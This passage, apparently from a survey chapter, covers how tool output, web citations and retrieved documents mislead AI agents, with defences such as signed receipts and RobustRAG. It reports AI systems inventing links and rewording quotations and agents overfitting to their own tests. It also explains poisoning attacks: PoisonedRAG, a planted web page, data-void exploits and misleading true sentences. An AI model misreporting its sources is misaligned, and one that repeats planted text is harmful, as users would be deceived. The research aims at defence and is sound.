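The 100% for scope is less surprising given the wording of the tool results. The warped text in those cases included the false statement "Searched the FULL text" and permission to report the term as absent from the transcript. The clear text included an instruction not to report it as absent. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the missing facts from the effect of the instructions. The agents also couldn't make a second tool call. Jeffries built the cases around known faults, so the rates don't measure how often such faults occur.

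Clear wording hardly helped with provenance, which here means the numbering system that an identifier belongs to. The user asked for the number of a scanned page, but the output contained only a document number. Only 7 of the 120 answers under the clear wording correctly said that the output had no scan number. Most of the rest gave the document number, even though the text labelled it "doc:". This repair was also weaker than the others, since it added a label but no warning. The mistake is easy to miss later because all but two of the document numbers were also valid scan numbers for unrelated items. Jeffries concludes that software should enforce the distinction, for example by rejecting a document number where a scan number belongs.

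Having a second model check the answers gave no protection. Jeffries wrote a false answer for each case and asked three verifying models whether the tool's output supported it. For scope, completeness and uncertainty, they accepted the false answer all 90 times under the warped wording and rejected it all 90 times under the clear one. For provenance, they accepted it 18 times out of 30 under the warped wording and 14 times out of 30 under the clear one.

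The verifiers had reason to accept the false answers, because the warped output did support them. A further test used 46 false answers that agents had written. Asking the verifiers whether an answer was correct, rather than merely supported, made no difference by itself, and they still accepted 98%. When they also received the missing facts, they accepted none. A verifier that reads only what the agent read lacks the same facts, much as Lean4Lean had the same fault as the official kernel.

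So the formatter is part of the trusted base, even when the tool behind it always computes correctly. People can inspect the formatter, though. Jeffries gave two coding agents a short prompt asking them to compare each formatter's text with what the code did. They found both faults that were still live in the archive system and twelve others.

### Measuring influence

A result is correct if it agrees with the facts or the computation it reports. Its influence is a separate matter, and one can measure it only by comparing runs of the agent. Let P(a | r) be the probability that the agent's next action is a after it reads result r, with everything else held fixed. One way to define the influence of r relative to another result r′ is

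I(r, r′) = ½ Σₐ |P(a | r) − P(a | r′)|.

This is 0 if the agent behaves the same in both cases and 1 if the two results never lead to the same action. With only two possible actions, it equals the difference between two rates. If making an unsupported claim counts as an action, the influence between the two wordings in the scope cases was about 0.92.

What the comparison measures depends on the choice of r′. Leaving the result out shows the effect of having one at all. *TACO* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, takes the outcome with a tool call and subtracts the outcome without it. The difference is positive if the call turned a wrong answer into a right one, negative if it turned a right answer into a wrong one, and zero otherwise. This measures benefit rather than influence, so a call that replaces one wrong answer with another scores zero even though it changed the answer.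 Removing a step can also put the agent in a situation it would never normally meet, so *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) replaces the step with a newly sampled one instead. If r and r′ are both true, any difference in behaviour must come from something other than their truth.

Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, ran this last comparison with a deterministic chemistry simulator. They stopped GPT-5.2 just after its simulation finished and continued from that point in two ways. In one, the simulator's report appeared in the model's context. In the other, the model received a table of contents and could open individual sections. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report in context and 61.8% with the table of contents.

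The agents often ignored the report and read a second output file they had asked the simulator to write. In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the other file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read only the second file, cut off the last digits and chose 2.750 from the options. Both files were right, and rerunning the simulation would have confirmed it. Telling the agents to round correctly didn't help, but telling them to answer from the report did.

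### "No matches found"

Suppose a company asks an agent to close a customer's account if the customer owes nothing. The agent searches for unpaid invoices in the customer's name. The search tool checks only the first 100 of 5,000 invoices and returns "No matches found". This is true of those 100 invoices, but the agent takes it to cover all 5,000 and closes the account.

The result should barely have changed the agent's mind. Suppose that 20% of such customers have one unpaid invoice, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the list. The tool would miss it 98% of the time. After "No matches found", the probability that the customer owes money is

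(0.2 × 0.98) / (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8) ≈ 19.7%.

The search lowers the probability from 20% to 19.7%, but the agent acts as if it were zero. To measure the effect of the wording, one could rerun the agent with "No matches in the first 100 of 5,000 invoices" and compare how often it closes the account.

Using Jeffries's audit prompt revealed that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent system, reported a message as not found when it was just older than the recent history the tool had searched. A project maintainer has since accepted a fix. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends recording whether a lookup succeeded and found nothing, failed, or returned stale data. Even when a lookup succeeds and finds nothing, this proves absence only if the source covers everything relevant.

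A search tool can mislead an agent by returning only some of the matches. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks such as cancelling a named person's flight reservation when two reservations matched the name. If the search returned only one of them, with no sign of the other, 36 older agents went ahead 79% of the time on average, about as often as when only one reservation existed. They went ahead 54% of the time if the search also gave a count of two, and 20% if it listed both. Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models never went ahead when they saw a count or a full list, but they did so in at least 93% of runs when nothing pointed to a second reservation.

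Better models can't close this last gap by themselves. If every lookup returns the same result whether one record matches or two, the agent can't tell the two cases apart, so it must act without asking equally often in both. A more cautious agent would ask more often when two records match, but also when only one does.

### True but selected, true but irrelevant

Software often selects evidence without anyone choosing what to leave out. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) studied a deployed system in which the code around the model had shortened 3,827 of 11,189 tool results to fit a size limit. Among the calls with shortened results, one field reached the model 99.3% of the time and another only 4.7%.

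People can also select true statements to mislead, which psychologists call paltering. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* by adding one sentence, based on the source material, to evidence that a model had already judged correctly. In one code review, they added a note that a particular memory write stayed within bounds. The model then declared the code safe with 98% confidence, although the code had an unrelated flaw that let attackers inject HTML into a web page.

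With up to ten tries per question, such sentences overturned 54.9% of the correct answers of eight proprietary models and 80.0% of those of ten open-weight models. The figures for code are weaker evidence than they seem, because half of the code samples had a vulnerability and the open-weight models averaged only 54.4% accuracy before the attack, so many of their "correct" answers may have been guesses. On medical questions, where the models did better before the attack, the attacks overturned 57.8% of the proprietary models' correct answers and 66.8% of the open-weight models'. A model-run audit flagged between 3% and 12% of the sentences as containing invented facts, so most of them were true.

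Giving the model all the evidence doesn't always solve the problem, because the model may do the selecting. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave models evidence both for and against a claim and let them answer "conflicting". Four individual models still chose one side in 21.3–48.0% of cases. (These rates depend on the dataset's own labels, which nobody has independently confirmed for the conflicting cases.)

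Text can cause errors even when it doesn't favour any answer. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems. One problem asks how old Jessica is now if she is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. The answer is 24, with or without an added sentence about the age of Claire's father. The researchers tried many such sentences on each problem. Of the problems that the models of the time could originally solve, they solved no more than 18% every time, whichever sentence was added. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information helped.

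Irrelevant text affects newer models less, but it can still lower their accuracy. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 on harder tasks. Adding a random document to the prompt lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a competition mathematics set from 87.7% to 81.3%. Tools such as a retriever and a calculator improved results on clean prompts, but on noisy prompts models did worse with the tools than without them. The size of the effect depends on the task. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) found that most of the open-weight models it tested on short logic puzzles stayed accurate with 32 irrelevant rules added.

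### Unchecked text from checkable tools

Often, only part of a checkable tool's output can be checked. A compiler's error message may quote the faulty line, including any comment on it, along with file names that somebody chose. A test runner prints test names and whatever messages the tests' authors wrote. If a failing test prints "known problem, safe to ignore", rerunning it will confirm that it fails and prints those words, but not that the problem is safe to ignore.

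Even routine notices change what agents do. *TurnCost* (2026) examined coding agents whose tool output was cut for length. When a notice reported the cut and suggested how to narrow the search, 76.9% of the agents' next actions narrowed it, compared with 44.0% when the notice only reported the cut. The comparison is rough because only 50 notices lacked the suggestion and the two kinds were not assigned at random. The suggestion helped here, but tool output can also carry text that someone wrote to take over the agent.

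One remedy is to return less text. A tool with only two possible outputs can lead to at most two patterns of behaviour from any given starting point, whoever controls the tool. This limits how many ways the tool can influence the agent, but not how large the effect can be, since a single "True" might release a large payment. The agent also loses useful detail. If it learns only that compilation failed, it has to find the error without the message that would have located it.

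### Influence on the answer and influence on the goal

A useful result has to influence the agent. If the agent would have done the same thing without searching for unpaid invoices, the search was a waste of time. A useful tool's safety therefore can't come from having little influence on the agent.

A tool result should be able to change only some parts of the agent's behaviour. In the invoice example, the company has set the goal and, in effect, a list of permitted actions: read the invoices, close this account or ask a person. A search result should affect which of these the agent chooses, but it should not add "email the customer list to this address" to the options or replace the goal. One can test this by varying the result over many runs and looking for any action outside the list, though, as with exploits, finding none doesn't prove that none is possible.

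Irrelevant text may affect an agent's goals as well as its answers. Lee and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions meant to reveal whether a model has a survival instinct. With an unrelated document in the prompt, the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, fell from 84.7% to 49.5%. A change in answers to such questions doesn't show that an agent would pursue a different goal, but it is a reason not to assume that only hostile text could make it do so.

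Software outside the model can enforce a list of permitted actions, and some recent designs do this systematically. But the list would not have prevented the agent from closing the customer's account, because that action was permitted. Preventing that mistake requires a rule about what the agent must establish before it acts. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) tested whether agents follow such rules on their own. Before refunding a charge, for example, an agent had to look up that particular charge, and finding a different charge for the same amount didn't count. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, correctly judged 97.7% of proposed actions when it only had to allow, block or defer them. When it had to gather the evidence and then take a single action itself, it succeeded in 60.3% of cases.

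The tool can enforce the rule instead. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues gave some customers in a simulated shop a namesake with the same postcode. The shop's original lookup returned the first match. When that was the wrong person, 13 older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The researchers then made the lookup withhold every account until the user supplied a matching street address. With honest users who knew their address, this made changes to the wrong account impossible, and agents completed 66.5% of the tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was no namesake. But the lookup would also open the account to anyone who knew the customer's address, so a real shop would still need to confirm who was asking.

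## Web search with quotations and sources

The researchers could make the simulated shop's lookup safer because they controlled both the tool and the records. An agent that searches the web depends on pages that strangers write and can change. But it can attach a link and a quotation to each answer, so someone else can check it without repeating the search.

Suppose someone asks how many people work at a battery maker's new factory. The agent answers "400", links to a local newspaper article and quotes the words "the factory employs 400 people". This answer involves four claims that people often treat as one.

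| Claim | How to check it | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The page exists | A program requests the address | The agent made up the link |
| The page contains the quoted words | A program searches the text | The agent reworded the quotation |
| The quotation supports the answer | A person or a model reads both | The article is three years old |
| The answer is true | Somebody finds out how many people work there | The newspaper was wrong |

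A program can check whether the cited page exists and contains the quoted words, as long as the page is online and the site allows the program access. Deciding whether the quotation supports the answer takes judgement. For example, an agent might quote "the factory employs 400 people" from an article whose full sentence is "The company claims that the factory employs 400 people, but the union counts 250." The quotation would be exact but would misrepresent the article. To find out whether the number is true, somebody has to look beyond the article and consult the payroll or count the workers.

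### Two early systems

Researchers began to train models to cite web pages in 2021, when Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to search the web, follow links and save quotations to support its written answers (*WebGPT*, 2021). The quotations let the people who graded answers during training judge them without researching every question themselves. The team warned that a sufficiently capable model might learn to pick sources that graders would find convincing, even if those sources did not fairly represent the evidence.

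*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that supports its answers with quotations from pages it retrieves. While the model was writing a quotation, the software let it produce only text that appeared word for word in the retrieved page. People then judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. Both were true for 80% of answers on a set of factual questions and 67% on a set that called for longer explanations. When the model declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure about, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

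Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on questions designed around common misconceptions, and concluded that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". For instance, a model could answer that Red Bull gives people wings and quote the slogan exactly as evidence.

### Made-up links and altered quotations

Several years later, commercial systems still made mistakes that a simple program could catch. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave when answering research questions. When a link failed, their program searched the Wayback Machine, a web archive, for an old copy, which would show that the page had once existed. If there was none, the researchers concluded that the page had probably never existed.

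Between 5% and 18% of each system's links failed, and 3–13% had probably never existed. The worst results came from Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep-research mode, in which the model searches many times and writes a long report. It gave about 113 links per question, and 13.3% of them led to pages with no trace in the archive. (The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may have been real.)

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a link checker as a tool and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the tool could not classify 10–20% of the links the models proposed, often when a site blocked automated visitors. When the researchers tried 600 of these in a real browser, 11% were dead. The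 tool helped only if the model acted on its results. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, checked quotations as well as links. For its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Of 2,709 answers from May and June 2025, 31% had significant sourcing problems, such as a cited page that did not contain the claim. The rate was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the others. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity reworded a union leader's statement inside quotation marks and added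 two quotations that appeared in none of its sources.

These were free versions of the products. In the BBC's part of the sample, the share of answers with any significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months. Broadcasters also compete with AI assistants for audiences, so they are not neutral judges. But it is easy to confirm that a quotation was invented, and a restriction like GopherCite's would have prevented this.

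### Working links that don't support the claim

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions. A program extracted each claim with its link and fetched the page, and language models judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 76.8%, while GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%.

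Onweller and colleagues call this last measure factual accuracy, but it measures whether the cited page supports the claim. A false claim passes if the cited page contains the same error, and a true claim fails if the agent cites the wrong page.

The method may also exaggerate the problem. When a link came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every earlier sentence without a link, though it may not have been meant to support them all. The judge counted uncertain cases as failures, and the researchers calibrated it on only 50–100 human-reviewed judgements. Still, *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025) reports a similar range, with citation accuracy between 40% and 80% across search engines and deep-research agents.

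More searching made the citations less reliable. The cited pages supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's claims when it could make at most two tool calls, but only 16.7% when it could make up to 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts from different sources as the material grows. If so, giving an agent more searches can broaden its report but make each claim harder to trust.

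*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines where such errors arise in three open-source systems. In these systems, some agents search and summarise, and a coordinating agent writes the report from their notes. Agents that summarised one page at a time made mistakes in 0.9–14.9% of sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, an agent that summarised all of a search's results together made mistakes in 62.0%.

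The coordinating agent introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the agent's errors were statements that its inputs did not support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. Hirsch and colleagues raised the share of claims with adequate citations by 5% by giving the agent original excerpts instead of notes and telling it not to use uncited material. Their results come from only 20 tasks and rely on a language model as judge, which agreed with people on 38 of 50 sentences. The people sometimes disagreed with each other too, so even a very good program could not have agreed with all of them on every sentence.

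### Five articles, one press release

Suppose the newspaper page is real, the agent has quoted it exactly, and the quotation supports the answer "400". The agent might then look for other articles that give the same number. This agreement, called corroboration, makes the number more likely to be right if the sources are independent.

Suppose the agent initially assigns a 50% probability to the factory employing 400 people. Each article would report 400 with probability 0.8 if that number is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. One article that reports 400 multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, raising the probability to 80%. Five independent articles that all report 400 multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, raising it to 99.9%.

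Now suppose that all five journalists copied the number from one company press release. If the release is wrong, all five articles are wrong. Together they provide no more evidence than one article would, so the probability stays at 80%.

Usually, the agent doesn't know whether the journalists copied. If there is a 10% chance that they all did and a 90% chance that they worked independently, the odds after five matching articles are

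(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8⁵) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵) ≈ 18.5,

or a probability of about 95%. A small chance of copying has raised the chance of error from 0.1% to 5%. Finding five more matching articles would lower the probability, to about 90%. Ten independent journalists would rarely all agree, so such perfect agreement is a sign that they copied.

In one example from the EBU report, ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Justin Trudeau had called American tariffs a "stupid trade war". His actual words were "It's a very stupid thing to do", but several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. Radio-Canada's reviewer thought this was probably the source of the mistake. Checking the quotation against those outlets would have seemed to confirm it.

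A program can look for shared phrases, and an agent can try to trace a number to its first publisher. These checks can miss a shared source when a journalist has completely rewritten a press release or two journalists have spoken to the same person. In another answer that the EBU examined, Gemini cited a Wikipedia page for a claim about Elon Musk. The page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and referred to a paywalled newspaper article, so a reader could not trace the claim to its origin.

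AI-written pages make it harder to check a claim by comparing sources. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that four popular AI search engines cite such pages in answers about politics, health and the environment. Several pages from the same model could repeat the same mistake without copying from each other. People can also plant matching documents to mislead an agent that accepts whatever most sources say.

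The best second source draws on different evidence from the first. For the factory, a payroll record would be more useful than a sixth article, though the company could have supplied false figures for that too.

### Proving where a page came from

Several tools can prove a text's provenance. Most use a *hash*, a short string computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, the hash will almost certainly change.

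The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for signed content records. Suppose the battery maker issues its press release as a PDF. Its software attaches a record of who made the file and with what program, adds a hash of the contents, and signs the record with the company's private key. The reader's software computes the hash again, uses the matching public key to check the signature, and checks that an authority it trusts has certified that key. If these checks pass, the holder of the key signed this file and nobody has altered it since. A missing record doesn't prove forgery, because anyone can remove it.

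Most web pages have no such signature. A browser uses a protocol called TLS to check that it has an encrypted connection to the right server, but this doesn't let the user prove to anyone else afterwards that the page came from that server. The browser and the server share the keys that authenticate the page, so the user could have used them to forge it.

TLSNotary solves this by adding a second party, the verifier. The user and the verifier each hold part of the browser's keys, which they keep secret from each other, and together they carry out the browser's side of the connection. The user therefore can't forge the server's messages alone, and the verifier can't read the page. Once the user has committed to a record of the session, they can reveal selected parts, and the verifier can confirm that these match what the server sent. The website doesn't have to change anything. If the verifier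 signs a statement for other people, those people have to trust that it didn't conspire with the user. The proof shows only that a particular server sent the text, which may still be false.

Neither tool shows whether an agent opened a page or what it did with it. Basu (2026) proposes signed receipts for this in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. The software that runs the model's tool calls writes a receipt for each one, with an identifier, the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output, and signs it with a secret key that the model never sees. The model receives the identifier with the output, and cites the identifier beside each claim it bases on that output. A checker can then look up the receipt, and will find no valid one if the model cites a search it never ran.

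The receipt also lists simple facts from the output, such as the number of results, so the checker can catch a model that reports "nothing found" when the search returned three items. In Basu's formula, the signature covers the hash of the output but not this list, so a careful checker would extract the facts again from the stored output. Because checking a signature requires the same secret key that made it, these receipts convince only people who trust whoever runs the software.

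Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial cases, 1,200 of which contained planted errors. It caught 91% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean cases. Invented sources were the hardest to catch, and the system caught 78.4% of them. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than planted ones. Basu also stresses that a receipt remains valid when the tool's data is wrong. For example, the search that covered only 100 of 5,000 invoices would get a valid receipt for "No matches found".

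A receipt for fetching a page doesn't show that the page supports a claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that records of an agent's actions often don't show which source supports which claim. The later *Actions with Receipts* (2026) proposes reporting separately whether the record is intact and whether the evidence supports the claim.

An agent could use all these tools on the press release. The signature would prove that the company issued it, TLSNotary would prove that the company's server sent it, and the receipt would prove that the agent fetched it. These checks establish origin or integrity, not truth, so all three would succeed even if only 250 people worked at the factory.

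### Tests that depend on web pages

A fact from the web can also end up inside a check that looks purely computational. In *OpenSkill*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) studied agents that receive a task but no tests for it. The agent searches the web for background knowledge and writes itself a "skill", a set of instructions for tasks of that kind. It also collects facts for checking its work, such as the number of rows in a well-known dataset. A separate model session writes a test suite that uses these facts as expected values. The agent then revises the skill until every test passes, for up to three rounds.

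On the SkillsBench benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.6% with these skills and 25.5% without any. The best automated method that didn't use the web reached 34.7%.

The tests the agents made were much less useful for predicting success. Yan and colleagues compared them with the benchmark's hidden tests in 84 cases. The agent's work passed its own tests in 58 cases, but the hidden tests gave it any credit in only 33 of those, or 56.9%. Across all 84 cases, the hidden tests gave credit in 48.8%, so work that passed the agent's own tests was only about eight percentage points more likely to get credit than the work overall.

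Further revision could also lower performance. On a social reasoning benchmark, the score fell from 82.7% with a limit of three rounds to 78.0% with a limit of ten. Yan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning the agents fitted their skills too closely to their own tests.

Suppose a documentation page lists a dataset as having 1,000 rows, but the dataset's owners have since added 200. A test based on that page would reject a program that loads all 1,200 rows and accept one that drops the last 200. The test result would not show that an outdated web page was the cause.

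Yan and colleagues acknowledge that web sources may be noisy, outdated or contradictory, and call for tracking their provenance and validating them. The disagreement with the hidden tests could come from wrong facts, but also from tests that check too little. An agent that has the dataset can check a fact such as the row count directly, so the test no longer depends on the web page.

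## Poisoned document collections

In the row-count example, an outdated web page made a test reject a good program and accept a bad one. This was an accident, but someone who wanted the bad program to pass could have published the wrong number on purpose. Security researchers call this kind of attack *corpus poisoning*. The attacker plants documents in a collection so that a retrieval system returns them and a model repeats their contents.

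### How retrieval works

A collection may hold millions of documents, far more than a model can read for one question. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a program called a retriever picks out a few, and the model uses them to answer.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, describe the process in two steps. First, neural networks called encoders turn the question Q and every document T into vectors, which are lists of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The retriever gives each document a score,

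S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

where f_Q and f_T are the encoders and Sim measures how similar two vectors are. It fetches the k documents with the highest scores. In the second step, the model receives the question and these documents and writes an answer.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers and the question "How many people work at the factory?" becomes (2, 3). One common measure of similarity, the dot product, multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. A news report on the factory's workforce at (2, 2) scores 2 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 10, a guide to factory jobs at (0, 3) scores 9, and a page on battery chemistry at (3, 0) scores 6. A retriever that fetches two documents returns the report and the guide. If an attacker adds a page at (2, 3), it scores 13, and the retriever returns the attacker's page and the report, leaving out the guide.

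The retrieval score depends on what a text is about, so a false page planted in the collection can score as well as a true one. When the planted page is retrieved, it enters the model's evidence and displaces another text. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) studies this displacement separately because it happens before the model reads anything.

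### Being retrieved and being believed

Zou and colleagues identify two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retriever has to fetch it for the chosen question, and the model has to give the attacker's answer after reading it. In one of their examples, the question is who runs OpenAI and the attacker's answer is Tim Cook.

The two conditions can conflict. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the retriever almost always fetched texts that merely repeated the question, but these produced the attacker's answer for 3% of questions. False statements written without regard to retrieval succeeded for 69%, and texts designed to meet both conditions succeeded for 97%.

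The researchers tried this on 100 questions from each of three collections, planting five short texts per question. Their attacker could not read the collection or query the retriever or the model. The attack success rate is the share of questions for which the model, Google's PaLM 2, gave the attacker's answer.

| Collection | Documents | Correct answers without an attack | Attack success rate |
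|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 80% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 83% | 91% |

A large collection gives little protection, because a planted text only has to rank among the top few matches for one question. Five planted texts make up about two millionths of the smallest collection, but the system fetched only five documents per question for the model, and on Natural Questions about 96% of these were planted.

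These conditions favored the attacker. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that PoisonedRAG works only when, among the documents fetched, the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer. Many real systems also cut documents into chunks and use a second program to rerank them. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that existing attacks became much less effective after these steps, which they were not designed to survive. An attack designed for such systems did substantially better.

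### Planted pages on live search engines

In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes*, reprinted by the Namibian Sun, BBC reporter Thomas Germain describes a page he put on his own website. It ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first, and cited a made-up championship. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating his claims, although they sometimes noted that the page might be a joke. Anthropic's Claude did not present the claims as fact. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone had searched for the subject before, so his page had no competition.

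A *data void* is a subject with few or no reliable web pages about it. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested how easily somebody can fill one. They invented 56 harmless false claims, such as a rule that small aircraft at an air show are always red, and published one web page for each. They then asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The questions used the attacker's terms, as a person might after hearing the claim elsewhere.

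The planted page affected 31% of the 504 responses. The model did not endorse the page's claim in all of these, since seven only listed the page as a source. In 109 of the 504 responses (22%), the model used the page's content without any warning or expression of doubt. Sceptical questions made warnings more common but did not reliably keep the page out of the answer.

The website that hosted the page mattered most. Pages on new sites that the researchers had not submitted to Google appeared in none of 135 responses. Pages on a site more than six years old appeared in 78% of Gemini's responses, 52% of Sonar Pro's and 38% of ChatGPT's. Writing the pages in a style that AI search engines are supposed to favour made no detectable difference.

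### Noisy and adversarial error

An agent may be safer on a subject that many people have written about, because true pages could outnumber false ones, but whether they do depends on why pages are wrong.

Suppose an agent consults five independent sources on a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability 0.8. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which happens with probability

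10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.942.

Each source is wrong 20% of the time, but the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time, because three of the five sources are rarely wrong at once by chance, but an attacker can cause this deliberately. The table gives the chance that the majority is correct when an attacker makes some of the five sources give the wrong answer and the others are still right 80% of the time.

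| Sources the attacker controls | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% |
| 1 | 81.9% |
| 2 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 0% |

With three sources, the attacker decides the answer every time. Consulting 25 sources would raise accuracy above 99.9% if the sources made only ordinary errors, but an attacker with 13 of them would still decide every answer. The 80% measures how reliable sources are when nobody is trying to deceive the agent, not how many of them an attacker could control.

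An average over many questions also hides attacks on a few. If an agent is tested on 10,000 questions, an attacker who changes one correct answer to a wrong one lowers its score by 0.01 percentage points. The attacker chooses the question, which may be whether a supplement is safe for children.

Freivalds' check kept its guarantee even when an attacker chose the errors, because the attacker could not predict the random list. A majority vote has nothing comparable to hide from the attacker, so its protection depends entirely on how many votes the attacker can obtain.

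In practice, models may not even have a vote to protect them. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built artificial webs with 15,476 articles about invented people and organisations, so that models could not answer from memory. Although 43% of the sites had low credibility, GPT-5 answered 65.1% of the questions correctly. When the researchers placed a single false article, written for the question at hand, at the top of the first search results, its accuracy fell to 18.2%.

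True claims appeared in several independent articles, while the false claim usually appeared in just one. The agents could search and read for up to 100 rounds, but they rarely looked further and remained confident in their wrong answers. All six models tested came from OpenAI, and the newest, GPT-5, dates from 2025. Current models may therefore do better, but nobody could have predicted the 18.2% from the 65.1%.

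*SafeSearch* (2025) tested search agents on 300 cases with unreliable results and found that reminding them in the prompt to be careful gave only limited protection.

### Answering from each passage separately

A system can also limit how much one planted passage affects the final answer. In ordinary RAG, the model reads all the passages together, so a single planted one can change how it interprets the rest. The planted passage may contain false facts or instructions to the model, though instructions are a separate kind of attack. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, in which the model answers from each passage separately and the system then combines the answers. If the system fetches ten passages and one is planted, the attacker controls one answer out of ten.

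For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote, which makes it possible to prove when an attacker cannot change the result. Let k be the number of passages and k′ the number the attacker can plant. The planted passages push out at most the k′ lowest-ranked original passages, so the answers from the other k − k′ original passages remain. If the leading answer is ahead by more than k′ votes among these, no planted text can make another answer win.

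Suppose k = 10 and k′ = 1, so nine of the original answers remain. If six of them are A and three are B, the attacker can raise B to at most four votes, and A still wins. If five are A and four are B, the attacker can force a tie, so A is not guaranteed to win.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. It discards the rare keywords, then has the model answer again using only the rest. With ten usable answers, a keyword must appear in at least two of them, so one planted passage cannot introduce a word that no other answer contains. To calculate the guarantee, the researchers list every set of keywords that the attacker could cause to remain, generate the model's response to each, and take the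 worst. Another version has the model read each passage separately and adds up the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, which also limits the influence of any one passage.

The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using the majority vote for multiple choice and keywords for the other tasks. The last column is the share of questions for which the answer is certain to be right whatever an attacker writes in one of the ten passages, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works.

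| Task | Ordinary accuracy without RobustRAG | Ordinary accuracy with it | Guaranteed accuracy with one planted passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers (RealtimeQA) | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers (Natural Questions) | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Short biographies (score out of 100) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

Across the models and versions that Xiang and colleagues describe in detail, ordinary accuracy on questions fell by at most 7 percentage points. Scores for biographies fell by 1 to 15 points. The keyword version lost about 10 points on biographies with one model and 14 with the other, and the researchers note that extracting keywords can lose valuable information from longer answers. The system also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer. Each question set had only 100 questions, and there were 50 biographies.

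The guaranteed accuracy figures are lower than the accuracy under any particular attack because they assume the worst possible attack. When the researchers planted false facts in RealtimeQA, Llama 2 gave the attacker's answer to 76% of the questions without the defence and 11% with the keyword version of the defence.

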